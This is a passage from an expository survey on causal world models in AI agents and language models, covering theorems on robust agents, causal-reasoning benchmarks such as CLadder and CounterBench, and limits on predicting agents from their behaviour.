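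Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within the regret limit. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the options before any shift, the procedure still identified the direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

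This confirms that an observer doesn't need a near-perfect agent. But the simulation calculated the agent's decisions from the true environment, so it isn't evidence that training produces such agents. The observer also knew the payoff function and the list of variables, and could intervene on X and Y without seeing them.

### Agents that act on their environment

The restriction to decisions without side effects excludes most of what people mean by an agent. A car that changes lanes, for example, alters the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove the restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent among several is enough to recover the whole causal model and find good policies for the others.

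Ceriscioli and Mohan's shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an example in which the agent's decision D might affect Y through an intermediate variable X. The observer sets X to 0, which blocks the decision's influence on Y, and then mixes this intervention with one that sets Y to 1. The best decision switches at q = 5/7, so the probability that Y is 0 when X is set to 0 must be 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. When X is set to 1, that probability is 0.1, so X affects Y.

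The paper describes the payoff as "D AND Y", but its calculation rewards a decision that matches Y. With a true AND, choosing 1 would never be worse than choosing 0, so there would be no switch to observe. The example works with the payoff used in the calculation.

The shorter paper covers only optimal agents, and its algorithm doesn't recover the rules for variables that the decision affects directly. If the agent acts on X and X affects Y, the observer learns how Y responds to X but not how X responds to the agent. For a robot, the direct effects of its actions are much of what anyone would want to know.

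### Many goals instead of many shifts

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a set order or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it.

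The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time and the agent must attempt it 50 times. Before starting, the agent must commit to one of two goals, "at most k successes" or "more than k". A competent agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 39, and "at most k" from 40 onwards. The observer divides 40 by 50 to get the success rate, 0.8.

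If P is the true probability of a transition from one state to another, P̂ the observer's estimate, n the maximum depth and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability P = 0.8, the error is at most 0.08 when n = 50 and δ = 0.04. The same bound applies to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if it does so on goals up to a depth of 471. But for a transition that happens 1% of the time, the bound at n = 50 and δ = 0.04 is 0.02, twice the true probability. The theorem therefore doesn't require agents to know about rare events, which may matter most for safety.

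It also excludes agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent's choices can show which action is most likely to reach a state, but they don't put bounds on how likely any action is to reach it.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's condition didn't hold. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result supports the claim that the method tolerates realistic failures better than the earlier simulation did, though a 20-state environment is very small.

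This theorem's "world model" is weaker than the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem. Suppose a hospital's system records infection and fever, and every available treatment reduces either both or neither. The system can predict each treatment's results perfectly, and reach every goal that these treatments allow, without representing that infection causes fever. If a new drug lowers fever directly, the system has no basis for predicting whether the infection will clear. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

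### Chance, memory and partial views

The 2025 theorem assumes that agents see everything and never choose at random. It doesn't cover an agent that randomizes its answers, because such an agent has no clean switching point. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to these agents and replaces the limit on an agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret.

If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse side a fraction w of the time wins 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret as a share of the best score is 0.75w, so keeping regret to 3% limits w to 4%. An agent with low regret must therefore pick the better side of a lopsided bet almost every time, even if it randomises. But when the odds are 51 to 49, it can always pick the worse side and lose only about 4% of the best score. Nayebi combines many such bets to show that low average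 regret is enough to recover an approximate model.

If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered model can be used to predict what happens if the agent takes a given action, but generally not to answer counterfactual questions. The two stories about the hospital's severe patients in the first section show why, because they imply the same result for every treatment policy but different answers about who would have survived.

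When an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so low regret no longer determines the mechanisms. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish certain histories. If two histories call for clearly different bets and the agent's memory treats them as the same, the agent must lose on at least one of them. But the agent need not remember a distinction that none of its tasks depends on.

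Other extensions weaken different conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers randomising agents that see only part of their environment, and requires them to handle fewer goals. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, allow partial views if the environment regularly restarts, so that an observer can recreate a situation and query the agent again. They recover a model of the agent's future observations. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) considers agents that are competent with only some actions, and shows that their policies encode a partial model of those actions. This last result is the closest to real systems, which are good at many things but not everything.

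### Recoverable from behaviour, or stored inside

In the guessing game, an agent could consist of one rule: guess 1 if q is above 0.625. An observer can recover 0.8 from its behaviour, but no part of the agent stores 0.8 or represents Y.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to Richens and Everitt's title on the grounds that their theorem concerns an agent's behaviour, whereas having a world model is a matter of internal structure. The post compares this with a classic theorem in economics, which shows that if someone's bets are consistent enough, an observer can calculate how much that person values each outcome. The person needn't have any such numbers in their head.

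Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning either can be worked out from the other. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether the agent plans with it at all.

Limited memory is a reason to expect more than a list of rules, though. A yes-or-no variable has four possible local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or flip it. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of interventions, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same variables needs at most 1,023 numbers. An agent with limited memory could much more easily calculate its decisions from something like this model than store a decision for every combination. This makes an internal model plausible in large environments, but the theorems don't prove that the agent has one,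 because they place no limit on its size. Even a compact internal model might not have parts that people can recognise.

Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour has two advantages over inspecting its network. It works when the network's weights are secret, and it doesn't require a trained probe or converter, so there's no risk of crediting the network with a calculation that the converter performed. But it can underestimate how well an agent understands its environment if the agent plans badly.

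The procedure can also reveal mistaken beliefs. Suppose the agent in the guessing game wrongly thinks that Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and acts accordingly. Its guess switches at 0.556, and from that the observer calculates the agent's figure of 0.9. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own model, their algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound, whether or not the model is true.

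### Is building it in redundant?

Building in causal knowledge could be considered redundant, because any agent that meets the robustness condition already has that knowledge. Engineers could then train for robustness, and the agent would learn the causal model in the process. Richens and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Engineers built agents without explicit world models largely to avoid the difficulty of learning one, and if that difficulty is unavoidable, they no longer have that reason to leave the models out.

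The redundancy argument also depends on training producing a robust agent, which it may not do. The theorem shows only that an agent must have the causal knowledge if it is robust. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients are ill, and a test reads positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Illness causes the reading, but a model with the causal arrow reversed fits the clinic's records just as well. Then the machine jams and reads positive for everyone, and the clinic enters this fault into its diagnostic system. With the correct arrow, the system treats the readings as uninformative, classifies everyone as healthy and is right 70% of the time. With the reversed arrow, it calculates that 79% of patients are ill, classifies everyone as ill and is right 30% of the time.

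More records from before the fault can't show which arrow is right. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting. The missing information has to come from an experiment, observations from the changed environment, or an assumption that somebody builds in. The theorem therefore implies that built-in knowledge is more valuable when the training data leave the arrows undetermined, and closer to redundant when the agent can run plenty of experiments of its own.

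An agent can also have causal knowledge sooner if it is built in rather than learned. The theorems describe agents that have finished learning and don't cover how much data they needed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that has the correct causal direction between two variables with one that has it reversed. When an intervention changes the cause, the correct model adapts faster by a large factor. This fits the argument from independent mechanisms, because the correct model only has to relearn the cause's own distribution.

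Richens and Everitt suggest that people will always be able to extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller, even one that manages a system no human understands. In principle, this would make readable architectures unnecessary, but the practical obstacles are severe. Nayebi puts the number of test goals in the 2025 proof at the order of n·|A|·|S|², where n is the depth of the goals, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the experiment's 20 states and 5 actions, at a depth of 50, that is about 100,000 goals. An environment with 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, so |S|² alone is more than 10¹⁸.

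The observer also has to name the variables before starting, which was already the hard part of building causal structure into networks that process images or text. Engineers who install a causal model at a chosen place in the network at least know where to look for it.

An installed graph may be wrong, however, because it reflects what an engineer believed, whereas a model recovered from a robust agent is accurate to the extent that the agent is robust. The theorem implies that, apart from the exceptions with probability zero, an agent that takes all its decisions from an incorrect model of what affects its payoff can't be optimal under every local intervention. Some change, like the jammed machine, will expose the error.

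### Why causal features can still lose

These theorems may seem to contradict the 16 real tasks on which models did best with every available feature. But knowing the causal graph is different from using only causes as inputs. In the clinic, the test reading is an effect of illness, so the rule "use only causes" would discard it. The three possible systems get the following share of diagnoses right:

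| System | Machine working | Machine jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the reading | 90% | 30% |
| Ignores the reading because it isn't a cause | 70% | 70% |
| Has the causal model and knows about the fault | 90% | 70% |

The system with the causal model uses the reading only while it is informative. Nastl and Hardt compared systems like those in the top two rows. Their models received neither a causal graph of all the variables in the data nor a description of what had changed, so none had the advantage shown in the bottom row.

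The shifts also differed from those in the theorem. A model without causal knowledge must fail under some local intervention, but that intervention may never happen when a model moves from one state to another. If the machine never jams, always trusting the reading works as well as having the causal model. Low error across a few naturally occurring environments is a much weaker condition than the theorem's, so the models that did best on those tasks needn't have learned a causal model.

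## How much causal knowledge do language models pick up from ordinary training?

The clinic's records fitted two opposite causal arrows equally well. A large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, could get the right arrow from a medical textbook. It might only learn to repeat causal statements that people have written. It might instead learn general rules for inferring causes and apply them to cases nobody has written about, or build a world model because that helps it predict text. Any of these could produce the right answer to a familiar question, so researchers need unfamiliar questions to tell them apart.

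### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal knowledge and cannot be causal themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. Observational data alone don't determine what an intervention would do, however much data there is. This is the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues.
2. A language model's training text is observational data.
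3. Some of that text states causal facts, such as that air gets colder with altitude. A model can learn these facts as associations between words.
4. When a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and giving that answer reduced its training error.
5. A language model is therefore a "causal parrot". Since people also write false things about causes, it will be right on some questions and wrong on others.

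The third step is the most original. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because rich countries have more of both. Figures on chocolate and prizes can't establish this explanation. But if a text says that wealth affects both and neither affects the other, a reader can conclude that handing out chocolate would produce no extra laureates. In Zečević and colleagues' worked example, a country has a one in four chance of having many laureates, regardless of any intervention on its chocolate consumption. A model only observes the sentence about wealth, but the sentence's content answers a question about an intervention.

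Text also records the results of experiments, including randomised trials, which Zečević and colleagues call a loophole in the theorem. They accept that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can give the right answer about the intervention, wherever it got the fact. By that standard, a model that only repeats what it read in a report of the hospital's trial does have causal knowledge of the hospital.

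The fourth step is much harder to accept. The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from data without causal assumptions, but a reader who has the assumptions can derive new conclusions from them. Textbooks contain the formula that gave the hospital's 25%, and a model that had learned to apply it could use it for a hospital that appears in no text. Zečević and colleagues call the fourth step a conjecture. They consider it close to infeasible to prove, because that would require tracing the causal statements in the training data and showing that they are the answers training favours. They tested only whether models give the right answers.

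Zečević and colleagues' results don't clearly favour the conjecture. They tested GPT-3 on 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. It got 45% right, while answering "yes" every time would score 75%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all 20 right, and GPT-4 got them all right without examples. In a second set of 15 questions, six concerned invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly when the prompt included worked examples. It can't have recalled facts about the invented things, but Zečević and colleagues warn that it may have copied the pattern of the examples or seen an earlier version of the experiments in training.

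### Formal questions with invented variables

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the test has about 10,000 questions at Pearl's three levels. A program calculates each answer from a causal graph and translates the problem into ordinary language. Some versions use nonsense words or causal relations that contradict common sense, so that remembering facts doesn't help.

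Here is an item in that style, with the hospital's numbers and invented names. Quib affects molp and tarv, and molp affects tarv. Half of all people have quib. Among people with quib, 40% of those with molp get tarv and 60% of those without it do. Among people without quib, the figures are 10% and 20%. Would giving everyone molp make tarv less common? The answer is yes, because 25% of people would get tarv if everyone had molp, compared with 40% if no one did.

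If the item adds that 80% of people with quib and 20% of the others have molp, it can also support questions at the other levels. One is whether tarv is more common among people with molp than among people without it, which it is, at 34% against 28%. Another is whether tarv would have been more common among the people with molp if they had not had molp. It would have been, at 52% instead of 34%.

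In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested a range of models on them. The table includes two of the ten question types. "With reasoning" means the model works through the problem before answering. CounterBench is a separate test of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

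| | CLadder, all questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider bias | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 70.6% | 61.7% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 70.1% | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 84.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% | 52.1% |
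| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 100.0% | 79.1% |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores far above the early results, which were near 50%. It also did about equally well on the original versions with nonsense words (94.1%) and with relations that contradict common sense (95.2%), so it isn't just remembering facts about the world.

The random forest in the bottom row, which combines many simple decision trees, beat every GPT model that answered without reasoning. This is a problem because the forest had no access to the causal graph and received only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two percentages and whether it contained the word "increase".

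### Are the high scores due to shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned patterns in how a program generates CLadder's questions. For many questions about interventions, comparing the first two percentages is enough to get the right answer. In the item about quib, 40% is less than 60%, so molp makes tarv less common, and the other figures aren't needed. This shortcut would fail if the figures for people without quib were 50% with molp and 10% without it. Giving everyone molp would then raise the overall rate of tarv from 35% to 45%.

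Models can learn such patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on published CLadder questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. Many copies of CLadder are online, so commercial models may well have trained on it, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted information from the questions. Removing the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the percentages were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Single words could also affect the answers far more than they should. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

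The last result is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning, but the deletions are weaker evidence against it. Someone who reads the item about quib without its first sentence can still guess from the layout of the percentages which variable to adjust for. Other questions can be answered from the graph alone. Clarke and colleagues' appendix gives the example of two independent causes of the same effect, where changing one cause never changes the other. A perfect reasoner's score therefore wouldn't fall to 50% when the percentages are removed. The effects in CLadder's everyday stories also tend to go in predictable directions, which makes informed guessing possible.

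The table has further evidence that shortcuts don't explain everything. The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under rules that involve no randomness. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got more than 93% of these right, so they must be using something that the forest's features don't capture. The collider bias questions contain a very easy shortcut, because the correct answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning still got 30% of them wrong, which also suggests that it wasn't relying only on shortcuts.

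CounterBench is the strongest evidence for Clarke and colleagues' position. All 13 of their results for language models without extra training were within 2.2 points of guessing. The benchmark's creators had also found near-random performance, as *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes. But it is strange that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did equally badly, and Clarke and colleagues tested the commercial models only with what they call a one-word prompt. The prompt's wording or the scoring could partly explain the low scores. The random forest scored 79%, which shows that surface features predict answers on this test too.

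Free-form questions also remain difficult. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six recent models to trace the consequences of a counterfactual premise through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11.

The best models of 2026 can often do formal causal calculations on problems with unfamiliar names, at least when they reason before answering. CLadder can't show how well this ability would carry over to problems written by other people, and CounterBench suggests that it may carry over much less than the 94% score implies.

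### Teaching causal rules directly

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of whether models can tell which causal conclusions follow from stated correlations, with more than 200,000 items. Suppose there are no hidden causes. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B to C, so "A causes C" follows. If all three correlate, but A and B become independent once C is known, the arrow between A and C could point either way, as with X, Y and Z in the first section, so "A causes C" does not follow.

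In an early result, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid statements it finds. GPT-4's other reported figures imply that only about 15% of the statements were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 0.27.

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a causal rule from examples of it in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024). They trained a small network with 67 million parameters from scratch on about 175,000 examples of transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Each example listed the causal links in a chain of three to six randomly named variables, followed by a question about whether one variable causes another. One training set had only chains with every link pointing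 forward, while a mixed set also had chains with some links reversed at random.

| Test | Forward chains only | Mixed training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 7 variables | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| Some arrows flipped, 15 variables | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| All arrows reversed, 6 variables | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graph, 5 variables | 72% | 88% | 95% |
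| Branching graph, 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 86% |

When trained only on forward chains, the network did far worse than guessing on reversed ones. It had probably learned that whatever comes first in the text is the cause, which is true of every forward chain. Mixed training fixed this, but the reversed test is easier than it looks. Vashishtha and colleagues describe fully reversed chains as new to the network, but also report that random flipping put about 12,000 of them into another version of the mixed training set.

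The rule partly carried over to larger and differently shaped graphs. With mixed training, accuracy stayed above chance but fell steadily as the graphs grew. Someone who had fully mastered transitivity could follow 15 arrows as reliably as five, though more slowly.

A harder rule, d-separation, determines from a graph which variables are independent once others are known. A small network trained on this rule was 70% accurate on branching graphs with five variables, but only 52% accurate on those with 12, which is no better than guessing. Llama, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80% and 67% after training on the same rule. GPT-4 was near chance on both graph sizes.

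Training Llama on transitivity also raised its F1 score on Corr2Cause from 0.18 to 0.37, although it was not trained on that test. This is decent evidence that it learned something general from the examples, since Corr2Cause uses different wording and requires several steps. Training on d-separation raised the score only to 0.20. On a second benchmark, training on d-separation raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions about d-separation from 60% to 70%, but the reported percentages are all consistent with a test of just 30 questions, so the gain may have been only three questions.

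Vashishtha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-4 may have learned transitivity in a similar way, from rough demonstrations scattered across the web. If so, it would be doing more than repeating its training text, because it could apply the same rule to names it has never encountered.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A model could also acquire causal knowledge by learning how a system works in order to predict it. The theorems on robust agents don't guarantee this, because they apply only to agents that make good decisions across many shifts or goals, and a model that only continues sequences doesn't make such decisions.

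In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. The network had to predict a planet's next position from its past ones. In solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this easy for anyone who knows the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between planet and sun:

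$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

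They also developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They train copies of the network on many small artificial datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, then examine how the copies extrapolate. If the network has learned to generalise from that state, each copy should give the same answer for any two inputs that share it. Copies of the orbit network often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

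Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a similar result. They almost always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves, so it had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

A smaller experiment used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were advanced reasoning models in mid-2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the task was solvable. In the published example, the force times the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212 at both positions shown with a force, as an inverse-square law requires. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. The experiment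 therefore shows that the models failed to recognise where the law applies, which is different from not knowing it.

Accurate prediction is weak evidence of a causal model because different internal methods can give the same predictions. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, without any account of force. If a passing object knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, but someone who calculated forces could work out the new path from the planet's new position and velocity.

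### What explicit structure still adds

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of Vafa and colleagues' result to how the network received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances well enough to find the law of gravity.

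Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

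Restricting the network to two positions builds in a very simple assumption, that the distant past doesn't matter once the recent past is known. It adds no information about gravity. But the restriction also made the predictions worse, because a fitted ellipse is less affected by noise, so anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that used Kepler's method.

Being able to read a quantity from a network's activations doesn't mean the network uses it, as the experiments with probes and pronouns showed. And Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force-based network would do better in radically new situations.

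A prompt can add causal structure to a language model's reasoning by giving it a procedure to follow. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led models through a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, one question at a time. This improved results on the Corr2Cause benchmark for all five models they tried, and the improvement remained when they renamed the variables. Newer models that reason before answering may need less of this help.

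Structure outside the network has a more lasting advantage. A program calculates CLadder's answers from a graph, and it wouldn't change an answer because someone deleted "hard" from "hard-working". *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) divides a CLadder problem into extracting the causal concepts from the text and then applying the rules of causal inference to them. A language model could do the extraction and leave the calculation to the program, and a person could check the graph in between.

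Engineers still need a source for the causal graph. Large models have already learned many of the general causal facts that are plentiful in text, so engineers gain little by adding those again. But no book records how the doctors in one hospital choose whom to treat, or whether its testing machine jammed last week, so even a very large model needs another source for facts like these.

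## Does causal structure let people forecast what a system will do?

The third premise of the safety case is that causal structure makes a system more predictable. To test this, an observer predicts what the system will output after a specific change to its input or surroundings. Someone then makes the change and scores the prediction.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the output and predicts what the system will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is more relevant to the safety case because it concerns situations the observer hasn't seen. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges explanations by whether they let people infer outputs for other inputs (generality) and whether those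 inferences are correct (precision).

Accuracy alone can mislead. If nine changes in ten make no difference, an observer who always forecasts "no change" is right 90% of the time without understanding the system at all. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore measure an explanation by the difference it makes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

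A negative gain means that the explanation misled the observer.

### Predictable mistakes and unforeseen successes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake that is easy to forecast in *Would this change your answer?*. They prompted Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random fraction, rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

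Gemma isn't robust here, since a harmless renaming changes its accuracy. But someone who knows the names mislead it can forecast that "upper" and "lower" will cause the same mistake and that "multiplier" and "offset" won't. Someone who knows only that Gemma usually gets this function wrong would wrongly expect it to fail on the renamed version too.

By contrast, an observer can safely forecast that a strong chess program will beat almost any human opponent, but anyone who could forecast all its moves could play as well as it does.

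### Two agents and a barometer

Suppose two programs decide each morning whether a fishing boat sails. Storms come on 20% of days, exactly those when the barometer reads low. Sailing scores 1 on a calm day and 0 in a storm, and staying in port always scores 0.6. Both programs learn to sail when the reading is high and stay when it is low. The first program models a low reading as the cause of storms, while the second models falling pressure as the cause of both the low reading and the storm.

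Now someone pushes the needle to "low" and tells both programs. The first predicts a storm and keeps the boat in port. The second has no information about the actual pressure, so it uses the usual 20% probability of a storm. That gives sailing an expected score of 0.8, so the second program sends the boat out. The two programs had behaved identically until that morning, so no one could have told them apart from their records.

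Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can forecast from such records. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected score according to an internal causal model. This model is a mathematical description of its choices, and the network needn't contain anything that looks like it.
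- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. It can be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. Both boat programs are grounded.
- The observer knows the same probabilities, including the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. This requires records of every decision, so the agent must have done some exploring.

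An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

On 20% of days the needle would have read low anyway, so pushing it low changes nothing, and a grounded agent expects 0 from sailing and 0.6 from staying. On the other 80% of days the needle would have read high, and the records don't show what the agent thinks pushing it low would do. On those days it could expect any score from 0 to 1 from either choice. Overall, it could expect anything from 0 to 0.8 from sailing, and from 0.12 to 0.92 from staying.

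If the agent has no other information about the case, the smallest possible advantage of a decision d over an alternative d* is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(z)\,E_d[Y \mid z] - \big(P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big)$$

Here z is the value the intervention sets, P_d(z) is how often that value occurs in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average score when it does. If the result is positive, the observer can rule out d*.

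| Needle pushed to | First program's expected scores | Second program's expected scores | Possible advantage of sailing, given the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sail 0, stay 0.6 | Sail 0.8, stay 0.6 | −0.92 to 0.68 |
| High | Sail 1, stay 0.6 | Sail 0.8, stay 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.52 |

If someone pushes the needle to "high", every agent with these records will sail, whatever it believes about barometers, but if the needle is pushed to "low", the observer can't rule out either decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that a different formula wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because whenever the observer can't rule out a decision by this test, two agents with identical records could disagree about whether that decision is best.

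### When the bounds are too loose to help

Suppose the value z occurs with probability p whichever decision the agent takes. Under the formula, the observer can then rule out d* only if d's average score in training when z occurred exceeded d*'s by more than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.8, the difference must exceed 0.25. For p = 0.5 or less, no difference is large enough, so the observer cannot rule out d*.

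The bounds are therefore useful only when the intervention sets a variable to a value it already had most of the time. If an intervention fixes ten independent variables, each to a value it has on 90% of days, the combination occurs on only 35% of days and the observer can't rule out anything. Forecasts from behaviour work best for changes that resemble the training conditions, and people worry least about those changes.

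Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had high blood pressure. A second drug now sets every patient's blood pressure to high. The records are compatible with a model in which treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time, and with another in which treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time.

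The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other under different assumptions. A positive number would rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure is fixed, and the agent is perfectly grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
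| The agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the real score is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| In a new population, 90% of patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row holds for any data. If the agent learns only that some variable's mechanism has changed, its past behaviour doesn't limit what it might do next. Grounding in more environments tightens the bounds. For example, if the boat programs had also trained on days when someone had moved the needle, the first program could not have remained grounded with the same belief about storms.

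Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues compare the score the agent expects for a person with the score it would expect if that person had belonged to another group. Observing the agent's behaviour always leaves a range of possible differences that is 1 wide and includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

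They also give bounds on how much harm the agent thinks a decision does, meaning the share of people who would have done better under a default decision. The formula in the 2025 preprint can't be right as printed, because it gives a harm of 50% for a treatment that always works when the default works half the time, although nobody could do better under the default. If the default succeeds at rate s₀ and the decision at rate s₁, the standard bounds run from max(0, s₀ − s₁) to min(s₀, 1 − s₁). For the hospital's severe patients, 40% of whom survive untreated and 60% treated, the bounds are 0% and 40%. The two stories about these patients in the first section correspond to those two bounds.

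### If the observer knows the causal model

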